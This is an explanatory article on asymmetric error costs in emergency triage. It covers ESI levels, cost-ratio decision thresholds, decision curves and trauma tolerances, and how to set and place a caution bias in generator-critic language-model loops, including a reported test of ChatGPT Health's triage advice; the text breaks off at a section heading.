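# Asymmetric error costs and biased critics in generator-critic loops, with emergency triage as the example

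## Emergency triage, its two errors and the generator-critic loop

In a generator-critic loop, one language model, the generator, proposes an answer, and a second, the critic, reviews it and can object to it or change it. One model can also play both parts under different instructions. In emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, the loop can make two kinds of mistake, and one is much more harmful than the other. If the system leaves a patient with a brain haemorrhage in the waiting room, the patient may die. If it hurries a patient who could have waited, the mistake usually takes up a bed, some tests and staff time. A designer can respond with a biased critic, one deliberately made more likely to commit the less harmful error, which in triage is unnecessary escalation. Escalation means moving a patient to a more urgent level or sending the patient to emergency care.

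*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) is a perspective on language models that triage patients with little or no clinician involvement. It describes safe triage as a decision in which one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms. Someone who builds such a system has to decide how many false alarms one miss outweighs.

### The Emergency Severity Index

A triage nurse decides the order in which patients get care, without diagnosing them and usually before any test results are available. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent.

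The nurse works through four decision points in order. At point A, the nurse checks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as breathing support. If so, the patient gets level 1 and the process ends. At point B, a patient whose condition could easily deteriorate, who is newly confused, or who is in severe pain or distress gets level 2. At point C, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource each remaining patient will need. Laboratory tests count as one kind, however many the doctor orders. Imaging, intravenous fluids and stitches also count, but a physical examination, tablets and crutches do not. At point D, the nurse considers a more urgent level if the patient's heart rate, breathing rate or oxygen level is abnormal.

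The examples below come from *Chapter 9. Practice Cases*, a training set for nurses from an older version of the scale.

| Level | What puts a patient there | Practice case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lifesaving intervention now | Woman ten days after childbirth, bleeding heavily, blood pressure 86/40 |
| 2 | High risk, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Boy of 16 who struck his face diving into a pool and has tingling hands |
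| 3 | Stable, two or more kinds of resource | Woman of 68 with a displaced arm fracture after a fall on ice |
| 4 | Stable, one kind of resource | Carpenter with a 3 cm cut on the thumb |
| 5 | Stable, no resources | Man of 76 who cannot cut his hardened toenails |

Levels 1 and 2 measure danger, and levels 3 to 5 mostly measure workload, so a natural cutoff for "emergency" is between levels 2 and 3. Confusing a 4 with a 5 rarely hurts anyone, but recording a 2 as a 3 can leave a patient waiting while their condition gets worse.

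*Digital First Responder* (Lai and Liang, 2026) describes a case on this boundary. A 69-year-old man has a minor cut on the head from a collapsed ceiling. He is conscious, reports mild dizziness and walks around checking on other people, so a clinician in the field would probably rank him low. But he takes warfarin, a drug that stops blood from clotting, and he could be bleeding inside the skull. He needs a head scan immediately. Lai and Liang do not give him an ESI level. By the scale's definitions, a cut that needs only stitches is level 4, but the warfarin on his medication list makes this a head injury that could turn into a haemorrhage, which fits level 2.

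Nurses find point B hard. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research that puts their accuracy there at about 43%, and warns that patients aged 65 and over are at higher risk of getting too low a priority. In the 2020 edition's *Overview of the Emergency Severity Index*, the association described level 2 by telling nurses to ask whether they would give the patient their last open bed. It dropped the question in the 2023 edition because nurses in crowded departments had tended to set the level by the beds available rather than the patient's condition. Separating the two is useful when designing a critic, because crowding may change how much harm an unnecessary escalation does, but it does not change which patients are emergencies.

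### Two errors and how to measure them

Under-triage means assigning a patient less urgency than the case requires, and over-triage means assigning more. If the decision is simply whether to escalate, under-triage is a false negative and over-triage is a false positive. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the system escalates, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-emergencies that it escalates. Together, these two rates make up the system's operating point. Medical papers often replace the false-alarm rate with specificity, which is one minus that rate.

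Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) provide a large baseline for human triage in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*. They compared the triage level assigned at each of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments with what happened afterwards. They counted a level 3 patient who turned out to need a critical intervention as under-triaged, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two kinds of resource as over-triaged. By these rules, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. Sensitivity for critically ill patients was about 66% and specificity was 83.4%, so the false-alarm rate was roughly 17%.

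Rules like these classify a decision by its outcome, which the nurse did not know when making it. Suppose the man on warfarin is triaged at level 2 and his scan is clear. If he needs nothing else, Sax and colleagues would count him as over-triaged, although sending him for the scan was right. Clear scans are common. In *Head injury in older adults presenting to the ambulance service*, a study of one regional service in the UK, 2,111 patients aged 60 and over went to hospital with a head injury in 2020, and scans found a bleed in 162 of them, about one in 13. A count of over-triage therefore includes many sensible precautions as well as poor judgements. Other studies measure errors against a clinician's level or a handbook's answer, so their error rates are not directly comparable with the Californian ones.

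Many systems can estimate each patient's probability of emergency and escalate everyone above a cut-off, called the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more emergencies but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for one model, plotting sensitivity on the vertical axis and false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis at every threshold. The better a model separates emergencies from non-emergencies, the nearer its curve is to the top left corner. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen emergency higher than a randomly chosen non-emergency. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

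Choosing where a system should sit on its curve is a value judgment. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, express this judgment as a cost ratio, the cost of one missed emergency divided by the cost of one unnecessary escalation. At a ratio of ten, a missed emergency is as bad as ten unnecessary escalations. The higher the ratio, the lower the threshold for escalation should be. They also point out that a model given no instruction about the ratio still strikes some balance between the two errors, so a builder who doesn't specify a ratio accepts an unknown one.

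A threshold works as intended only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well calibrated model gives a 20% chance of an emergency, about 20 in 100 are emergencies. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives every patient half the true probability, its ROC curve is the same as that of a model that gives the true probabilities, but a threshold of 10% applied to its output works as a threshold of 20%, and patients with a real risk of 15% stay in the waiting room.

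### One pass through the loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) describes a simple form of the loop. A single model, with no extra training, runs under three prompts. The first produces a draft, the second produces feedback on it, and the third revises the draft using that feedback. Feedback and revision alternate until a stopping condition is met.

In an invented pass through the loop, the generator reads the record of the man on warfarin and drafts level 4, for a small wound that needs stitches. The critic receives the same record and the draft. It finds warfarin in the medication list and objects that a head injury in a patient on this drug can bleed inside the skull. The next step depends on the powers the designer has given the critic. In a revision, the objection goes back to the generator, which may move the man to level 2 or keep level 4 and give a reason. In an override, the critic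 sets the level itself.

Even a correct objection may not improve the generator's revision. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore evaluates a critique by the revision it produces, including whether the generator uses the feedback and improves the intended aspect. By that standard, a well-argued warning about warfarin fails if the man stays at level 4. The loop is also limited by what it can find out. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* stresses that the decisive sign may be one the patient has not mentioned. If nobody has recorded the warfarin, a critic that cannot ask questions can only let the draft stand or escalate on general suspicion.

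*TriageAgent* (Lu, Ho and colleagues, 2024) applies peer review to triage using several language-model agents. Each agent gives an ESI level and a confidence score, then examines the others' levels, reasons and scores. In the paper's example, a 28-year-old man has a stab wound in the neck, a large haematoma and an oxygen saturation of 89%. One agent first assigns level 2 with 80% confidence, then revises this to level 1 with 95% confidence after discussion. Under the system's rule, an agent adopts another agent's level if it finds the other's reasoning persuasive or if the other's confidence is higher. Because this rule favours neither more urgent nor less urgent levels, the loop has no biased critic, and a confident agent that thought the patient less urgent could just as easily lead another to change a correct level 1 to level 2.

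### Biased, strict and inaccurate critics

A strict critic demands more justification before it approves any draft, and objects to a weakly argued level 2 as readily as to a weakly argued level 4. An inaccurate critic misreads cases, so it passes bad drafts and objects to good ones. A biased critic treats the two directions differently. If it is biased toward urgency, it acts on evidence for raising a patient's urgency but ignores equally strong evidence for lowering it. On an ROC plot, bias moves the operating point along a curve, while inaccuracy lowers the curve.

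Results from single models show why the distinction matters. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. One of the tasks was to predict which patients needed admission. Claude Sonnet 4 had a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 76%. Qwen 3, with about 79% and 57%, leaned more toward admission. It caught about four more of every hundred patients who needed admission, but its false-alarm rate was 43%, compared with 24% for Claude. GPT-5 Instant leaned the other way, with a sensitivity below 25% and a specificity of about 85%, but its main problem was that it barely separated the two groups. It flagged fewer than 25% of the patients whom doctors admitted and about 15% of those they did not, so its flags carried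 very little information, and shifting its threshold would not have fixed that. These 2025 models were predicting admission, not reviewing another model's work, but a critic's errors need to be interpreted in the same way.

The bias also has to be deliberate. In *Development of a Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System*, Han and Choi (2024) built four agents in the roles of emergency physician, pharmacist, triage nurse and a doctor in charge who integrates the others' work. According to their results table, the system rated 11 simulated cases as more urgent than an emergency physician did, and one as less urgent, on the Korean five-level triage scale. Han and Choi describe this tendency as one they observed rather than designed. It may well be safe, but nobody chose its size, and a change of model or prompt could remove it without anyone noticing.

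### A prototype that leans toward caution

Lai and Liang argue for deliberately skewing triage toward caution, because underestimating risk can be fatal while overestimating it may only lead to additional tests. They accept more precautionary checks in exchange for fewer missed emergencies. Their proposed system has a data layer that supplies the patient's history in a standard electronic format, a triage model that assigns the ESI level, and a validation layer in which other language models act as judges.

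Lai built a proof of concept with MedGemma 27B, an open-weight model from Google with clinical training, and ran it on 100 cases from an emergency medicine handbook. The model matched the handbook's exact ESI level in 56% of cases. Lai and Liang compare this with 59% for human triage, a figure from other studies with other patients. The model under-triaged only 2 cases, and in 90% of all cases it cited the same risk factors as the handbook.

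If 56 cases were exactly right and 2 were too low, the remaining 42 were too high. Lai and Liang do not discuss those 42 errors, which are the trade-off for having only 2 cases rated too low. The harm is hard to judge because the article does not break the errors down by level. Raising a 5 to a 4 does little harm, but raising a 3 to a 2 takes a bed from someone. The article also does not compare the model with a version that lacks the cautious tuning. Lai and Liang mention both tuning for safety and a "guardrail bias" in the model, so the caution may come partly from the designers' tuning and partly from a tendency already present in MedGemma.

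The caution is also built into the triage model, which is the generator, and not into the judges. During development, the judges compare the model's reasoning with the handbook's explanations. In use, they would check samples of its output at regular intervals for signs of deterioration and pass cases of high disagreement to clinicians. Lai and Liang consider it impractical to run the judges on every decision, so the judges cannot be relied on to stop the man on warfarin from being sent to the back of the queue. Lai and Liang therefore make a case for skewing triage toward the safer error, but their prototype offers no evidence about putting the skew in a critic.

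### An illustrative cohort

To illustrate the arithmetic of such a critic, suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 50 of them are emergencies. A generator with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 sorts them before any critic intervenes. These numbers are invented.

| | Escalated | Not escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Non-emergencies | 95 | 855 | 950 |
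| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The generator catches 40 emergencies, misses 10 and raises 95 false alarms. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate are both lower than those of the nurses in the Californian records, though the definitions differ. Its false alarms outnumber its misses by more than nine to one, mostly because there are 19 non-emergencies for every emergency, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show that the generator strongly favours caution.

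A critic that may only raise urgency cannot change the decisions on the 135 patients already escalated. It works on the other 865, who include 10 missed emergencies and, for each of them, about 85 patients whom the generator correctly left alone. Escalating all 865 would raise both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate to 1, so a useful critic has to be more selective.

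## Deciding whether to favour the safer error, and by how much

Biasing a critic means choosing how far to bias it as well as in which direction. The size of the bias follows from how many times worse one error is than the other, and a few lines of algebra turn that ratio into a decision threshold.

Let p be the probability that a patient is an emergency, C_FN the cost of a missed emergency and C_FP the cost of an unnecessary escalation. Leaving the patient in the queue has an expected cost of p × C_FN, because that decision is wrong only if the patient is an emergency. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because that decision is wrong only if the patient is not. The system should therefore escalate when

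p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Moving the p terms to the left gives p × (C_FN + C_FP) > C_FP, so the system should escalate when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two error costs. If a miss costs r times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + r). A ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a ratio of 5 gives 16.7%, a ratio of 10 gives 9.1% and a ratio of 100 gives just under 1%.

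Any ratio above 1 puts the threshold below 50%, so some lean toward escalation is easy to justify in triage. Whether a critic should add more depends on the generator's current threshold. If the agreed ratio is 10, the threshold should be about 9%. A generator that escalates at 5% is already more cautious than that, and a critic biased toward urgency would move it further from the agreed ratio.

Small differences in the ratio can decide a case. In the UK ambulance study of older people with head injuries, about one in 13 had a bleed. A patient at that risk would wait under a ratio of 10 but be escalated under a ratio of 13. The man on warfarin is presumably at higher risk than the study's average patient, so he would probably be escalated under either ratio, provided the model takes the drug into account.

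The simple formula treats correct decisions as free. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give a fuller version that also includes the cost of a true positive (C_TP) and of a true negative (C_TN):

threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN)

Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, and they measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. They put a missed cancer at 95 and an unnecessary operation at 5. A detected cancer is still 15, because some patients do badly even after early detection, and a correct decision not to operate is 0. Detecting a cancer therefore reduces harm by 80, not 95, which is 16 times the harm of an unnecessary operation. This makes the risk threshold for operating 5/85, or about 6%. The equivalent correction in triage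 is to count only the harm that faster care would have prevented. If a patient assigned to level 3 dies but would also have died at level 1, the death doesn't count towards the harm of the miss.

The derivation also assumes calibrated probabilities, as do the two common ways of evaluating a model across thresholds that Millard (2025) compares.

### Calling a miss catastrophic does not set the ratio

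If a designer treats a missed emergency as infinitely bad, the threshold falls to zero and the system escalates everyone with any risk at all, which in practice means everyone. In the illustrative cohort of 1,000 patients, escalating the 865 whom the generator left alone would catch the 10 missed emergencies and add 855 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 85.5 times as bad as a false alarm. People who call a miss catastrophic may mean that it is 20 times as bad, or 200 times, and in this cohort those two ratios lead to opposite decisions about whether to escalate everyone.

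The break-even ratio would have been lower without the generator. Among all 1,000 patients there are 19 non-emergencies for each emergency, so escalating everyone is better than escalating no one when the ratio is above 19. The generator removes most of the emergencies, and only 1.2% of the remaining patients need urgent care, so a much higher ratio is needed to justify a critic that escalates all of them.

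Real triage tools also produce more false alarms for each additional severe injury caught as their sensitivity rises. When an ambulance crew chooses between a specialist trauma centre and a local hospital, it can make two errors: sending a patient with a severe injury to the local hospital, or one with a minor injury to the trauma centre. In *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022) modelled nine tools for England, using patient data in which 9.1% had severe injuries. Their figures imply that moving from a tool with 87.5% sensitivity and 62.8% specificity to one with 90.4% and 58.4% adds about 15 false alarms for each additional severe injury caught. Moving from there to 99.8% sensitivity and 2.5% specificity adds about 60 for each.

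### Ratios from clinical thresholds

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can treat, test or do neither, using the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Below the testing threshold the doctor does neither, above the test-treatment threshold the doctor treats at once, and in between the doctor tests first. In triage, the middle band would hold patients for whom one more question or a repeat set of vital signs is worth the delay. But the method needs data on a particular disease and treatment, and a single ESI level covers hundreds of conditions.

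Guidelines offer ready-made thresholds. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends urgent referral for most suspected cancers at a 3% risk, a ratio of about 32. Until 2015 the threshold was 5%, a ratio of 19. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025) report in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* that NICE chose 3% by clinical consensus, weighing earlier diagnoses against an overburdened service and needless anxiety, and that nobody has robustly evaluated the change. They argue for different thresholds on different pathways, lower where the first test is a cheap chest X-ray and higher where it is an endoscopy.

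They also warn anyone copying such a number that the average risk of a flagged group is higher than the risk of a patient who only just qualifies. Among women whose blood level of the marker CA125 is 35 or more, 9% have ovarian cancer, but a woman whose level is exactly 35 has a risk of only 1%. So if one in eleven of a critic's escalations turns out to be an emergency, the critic is not necessarily working at a ratio of 10. Its threshold is the risk of the patients it only just escalates, which may be far lower.

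Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, starts from a question a clinician can answer. In the example that Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use, a doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, with odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The analysis then scores a system by its net benefit:

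net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence) × w

Here w is the odds at the threshold, or one divided by the cost ratio. The result counts true positives after subtracting false alarms at the agreed exchange rate. For the illustrative cohort, per 1,000 patients, it comes to:

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Generator alone | Escalate everyone | Escalate no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
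| 1 | 50% | −55 | −900 | 0 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 21 | −140 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 30.5 | −45 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 39.1 | 40.5 | 0 |

The generator beats both blanket policies at any ratio between about 2.4 and 85.5. A decision curve shows how precisely the ratio must be known for a given decision, although it does not provide the ratio itself. A hospital whose staff put the ratio anywhere from 10 to 50 can adopt this generator without agreeing on a figure, but they would have to narrow that range before choosing how strongly to bias a critic.

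### Tolerances in trauma systems

Trauma systems have published acceptable rates for both errors. *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the US targets as at most 5% of seriously injured patients taken to hospitals without a trauma centre (under-triage) and at most 35% of patients with minor or moderate injuries taken to trauma centres (over-triage). According to Schellenberg's *Trauma Team Activation*, however, the American College of Surgeons sets a limit for under-triage but only suggests that over-triage typically runs at 25 to 35%.

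The numbers are based more on agreement than on evidence. *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center* (Davis, Dirks and colleagues, 2017) traces them through the College's manuals. The 2006 edition accepted 25 to 50% over-triage to keep under-triage below 5%, and the 2014 edition narrowed the range to 25 to 35%. Davis and colleagues found no study that validated either range. *The magic number* (Jammula, Bradburn and colleagues, 2018) also notes that the College gives limited rationale for the 5%.

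Under-triage rates in practice are far above the 5% target. Newgard and colleagues cite a review that found rates of 14 to 34%. Davis and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania study suggesting that trauma centres there would need five times their capacity to meet the target.

Many cost ratios can lead to the same operating point, which is a pair of tolerances for the two kinds of error. To work out which ones, we can use the base rate from *Prospective Validation of the National Field Triage Guidelines*, in which 3.1% of the injured patients whom ambulances took to hospital were seriously injured. Out of 1,000 such patients, a system that exactly met the US targets would catch about 29 of 31 serious injuries and raise about 339 false alarms. That is better than sending nobody to a trauma centre if missing a serious injury is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, and better than sending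 everybody if it is less than about 406 times as bad.

The same study measured a sensitivity of 66.2% and a specificity of 87.8%, which narrows the range a little. Moving from this performance to the targets would add about 25 false alarms for each additional serious injury caught, so anyone who prefers the targets considers a miss at least 25 times as bad as a false alarm. With a range of 25 to 406, the threshold could still be anywhere between about 4% and 0.25%.

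Borrowed tolerances also depend on the denominator, so a builder who promises "under 5%" has promised very little without specifying it. Davis and colleagues studied 7,031 trauma patients at a hospital in Fresno, California, where the College's "Matrix" method gave 45% over-triage and 24% under-triage. The method calculates under-triage by dividing the misses by all patients who did not get the full trauma team, including those who did not need it. Divided by the 2,282 severely injured patients instead, the same 1,256 misses give a rate of 55%. Over-triage falls from 45% when divided by full-team calls to about 18% when divided by the number of less severely injured patients.

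Davis and colleagues doubt that all of those misses were errors. The patients the method labelled under-triaged had better vital signs, lower mortality and fewer delays to surgery than the severely injured patients who got the full team.

### Asking clinicians and patients

Another option is to ask the people who live with the errors how many false positives they would accept to avoid one missed case. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, offered 75 patients and 50 professionals a choice between two versions of a bowel scan. One version found more cancers but sent more healthy people for a colonoscopy. The researchers varied the number of these false positives to find the most each participant would accept. The median patient accepted 4,250 extra false positives for one extra cancer found, and the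 median professional accepted 1,250. For one extra polyp, a growth that may become cancerous, the medians were 22 and 6.

These ratios come from bowel screening, where a false alarm leads to a colonoscopy, but they show how much patients and professionals can differ and how strongly the answer depends on the disease. The patients' figure for cancer was the highest option offered, so it is a lower bound.

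A quarter of the participants would not trade at all when the target was cancer. The researchers showed further slides about the harms to anyone who accepted the worst option, and about a third of these people then changed their minds. So some people had refused to trade because they had not pictured what a false positive involves. *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among 1,018 people in the UK. About two-thirds strongly favoured screening, and their modelled probability of choosing it was 76 to 92% even when it brought only harms. About a quarter weighed benefits against harms.

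Answers like these are hard to turn into a ratio because they barely change with the risk. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 87% of participants chose a test when their chance of cancer was 1%, and 89% chose it when the chance was 10%. Accepting a test at 1% implies a ratio of at least 99, three times NICE's. But patients do not always want more intervention. *Quantifying patient preferences for symptomatic breast clinic referral* interviewed 35 women and modelled which option best fitted each woman's preferences. In the model, watchful waiting suited 25 of them better than immediate referral.

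Clinicians tend to decide how far to favour the safer error by setting a tolerable miss rate. Most emergency physicians accept missing under 1% of heart attacks and similar cardiac events, according to surveys cited in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, and the Dutch family doctors in that study aimed for 0.1 to 1.0%. Such a figure sets no limit on false alarms. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* cites an analysis that included the harm false alarms cause through further testing and put the acceptable miss rate at 2%, twice the emergency physicians' limit.

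### Whether one death outranks any number of false alarms

Some people will object to weighing the two errors against each other at all. They may say that a death and a wasted bed are different in kind, so no number of wasted beds is as bad as a death. The participants who refused to trade in effect took this view.

The case for favouring the safer error has some force if a false alarm is only a nuisance, but false alarms can also injure people. Boone and colleagues told participants that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At the median patient's ratio of false alarms to extra cancers found, finding one more cancer would therefore mean eight or nine perforations in people who did not have cancer. In triage, a false alarm may harm someone else, because each unnecessary escalation can push another patient back in the queue. If every patient is escalated, a patient who is bleeding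 no longer gets priority.

Someone who cares only about deaths would still put a finite ratio between the harm of a miss and that of a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one missed emergency in ten leads to a preventable death and one unnecessary escalation in 2,000 fatally delays another patient's care. A miss is then 200 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold for escalating is about a 0.5% chance of an emergency. The dispute becomes one about how often false alarms do serious harm, which researchers can measure.

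Money spent on false alarms also can't be spent on other patients. *Cost-Effectiveness of Field Trauma Triage among Injured Adults* used data on 79,937 patients in the western United States to model a strategy with 98.6% sensitivity and 17.1% specificity, in line with national policy. The strategy would save 3.7 more lives a year across the six regions, at a one-year cost of $8.78 million. Over patients' lifetimes, it would cost about $1.3 million per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted by how healthy it is), compared with the study's limit of $100,000 for good value.

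England's usual limit is £20,000 to £30,000. Pollard and colleagues found that, within this limit, the best-value tools send at least 10% of seriously injured patients to a local hospital first. A health service may decide to pay more for trauma care, but it then has to say what it will give up.

### Who should set the ratio

Reasonable parties differ on how far to favour the safer error because they face different consequences. Yamin and colleagues give the examples of a crowded city department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent at midnight and a public payer. Wynants and colleagues add that long waiting lists make a false positive more harmful, because it delays patients who need care. They also observe that doctors and patients tend to weigh the errors differently, and hold that the patients' view ultimately matters more.

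That principle works well for an ovarian operation, where the same woman bears the harm of either mistake. In triage, escalating a patient benefits that patient but harms the others in the waiting room, so neither the patient nor the parent can fairly set the ratio alone. Dennison and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about screening, that public health bodies have a responsibility to appraise the benefits and harms because most of the public does not weigh one against the other.

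The body responsible for the whole queue, usually the hospital or the health service, has the best claim to choose the ratio. The US trauma guideline shows one way to involve others in such decisions. Newgard and colleagues convened ambulance clinicians, emergency physicians, surgeons, nurses, administrators and researchers, and considered comments from 3,958 ambulance clinicians. Their published roster includes no patient representative, which is a weakness, given how far patients and professionals disagreed in the bowel-scan experiment. The developer of a triage model can tell a hospital how many misses and false alarms to expect at each ratio, but has no special standing to choose the ratio.

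### A separate critic or a lower threshold

Once the hospital has a ratio, the designer has to decide where to apply it. To avoid counting caution twice, the designer can have the generator estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply the ratio only in the critic. Suppose instead that a generator has learned to inflate the odds of an emergency tenfold, and the hospital then applies a ratio of 10 to its output. The two multiply, so the system behaves as if the ratio were 100. A patient with a true risk of 1% appears to have a risk of 9.2% and gets escalated.

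Keeping the value judgement in one place also makes it easier to inspect and change. Wynants and colleagues argue that the threshold is not part of the model, citing heart disease prevention, where one set of US guidelines lowered the treatment threshold in 2013 and a later one raised it. A hospital that changes its mind in this way can adjust the critic and leave the generator alone. It can also respond to a crowded night without lowering any model's estimate of how ill the patients are.

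None of this requires a second model, however. If the generator reports a probability, a single line of code can compare it with 1 / (1 + r). This keeps the estimate as free of skew as using a critic does, and saves a model call on every case. An auditor can also read the line easily, whereas the effect of a prompt telling a critic to be cautious has to be measured. If the critic reads the same record and is no better at telling emergencies from non-emergencies, its bias only moves the system along the generator's existing trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms.

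A critic is worth using if it improves that discrimination, for example by noticing the warfarin that the generator overlooked. *Optimal Approach to Improving Trauma Triage Decisions* (2012) compares two hypothetical programmes for doctors deciding whether to transfer injured patients to a trauma centre. The first made doctors more willing to transfer patients, so they transferred more of those with serious injuries but also more with minor ones. The second made doctors better at recognising serious injuries. The researchers assumed that it would have half the first programme's effect on serious cases and no effect on minor ones.

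Better recognition cost $62,799 per quality-adjusted life year compared with current practice. The lower threshold gained more, but each additional quality-adjusted life year cost $104,975. If trauma-centre care were cheaper, the lower threshold could be the better choice, because false alarms would cost less. Both programmes were hypothetical and physicians made the decisions, so the study supports the reasoning but doesn't show how well a language-model critic would perform.

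The threshold formula also applies to the critic's extra escalations. At a ratio of 10, the critic should escalate a patient only if the chance of an emergency is at least 9.1%, about eight times the average among the 865 patients the generator did not escalate. If the critic escalates 50 of them and 5 are emergencies, it raises nine false alarms for each emergency caught, which is below the ratio of 10, so the escalations are worthwhile. With 4 emergencies, it raises 11.5 false alarms for each one caught, and the escalations do more harm than good. Even with 5 emergencies, the critic is justified only if lowering the generator's own threshold would have caught fewer emergencies for the same 45 false alarms.

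## Measuring and changing the cost ratio a language model acts on

A language model acts on some cost ratio even when nobody has stated one. A designer who wants a critic to act on a ratio of 10 therefore has to measure its current ratio first, because the critic may already be more cautious than that ratio requires.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, days after OpenAI launched its consumer health service, ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on written patient cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with measurements such as blood results and one with only symptoms and history. Three physicians classified the 60 cases on a four-level scale. A means staying at home and watching the symptoms, B having an appointment in the coming weeks, C seeing a doctor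 within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department immediately. Half of the cases had one correct level, and the other half had two acceptable neighbouring levels.

Each vignette had 16 variants, which combined two options for each of four factors: the patient's race, the patient's gender, a barrier to getting care, and an anchoring statement (a remark that could sway the judgement of urgency). This produced 960 responses. The prompt required a short explanation, a single letter and a confidence score, even if the model would normally have responded with a question first.

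ChatGPT Health recommended too low a level of care in 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). One patient with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and blood tests pointed to impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health repeatedly recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, on the grounds that the patient could still speak in full sentences. It also recommended too high a level of care in 65% of responses to patients who could have stayed at home.

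Race and gender had no statistically significant effect. The anchoring statement had a significant effect only in the borderline vignettes, where the share of shifted recommendations rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. A critic may face a similar influence in every case because it reads the generator's draft.

The 52% miss rate comes from two diagnoses. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, for the other five. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, the requirement to answer with a letter, and prompts that did not read like a patient's message. Ramaswamy and colleagues then added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), and ChatGPT Health missed none of them in 128 responses. Across both sets, the miss rate is 33 in 192, or 17%. The reviewer also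 said that the 16 variants barely changed the answers, so the 960 responses were a less thorough test than they might appear.

Another reviewer doubted that tidy vignettes represent what consumers type. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that standard wording let them isolate each factor, and that incomplete real messages were unlikely to produce better results. OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company argues that users can answer follow-up questions over several turns.

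Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the evaluation format affected the results. They ran one variant of each of the 60 vignettes through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used both the original wording and a patient-style rewrite with the same facts, and asked for either a letter or free text. Two language models converted the free-text answers into triage levels.

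| Wording and answer format | Acceptable level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy varied by a few points, but under-triage of the emergencies was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. Every miss in the patient-style free-text answers was a C, and many of these answers were conditional, telling the patient to be seen today and to go to the emergency department if their glucose was high. The scoring had to reduce that advice to one letter. A physician who audited some of the answers also disagreed with the D label for the asthma patient. Because each format produced new answers, the comparison cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in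 how it was scored.

The test therefore shows that a consumer product repeatedly missed one kind of evolving emergency. It is weak evidence for a general miss rate of one in two, and it doesn't show whether the model underestimated the danger or recognised it and still advised waiting.

### Recovering a cost ratio from decisions

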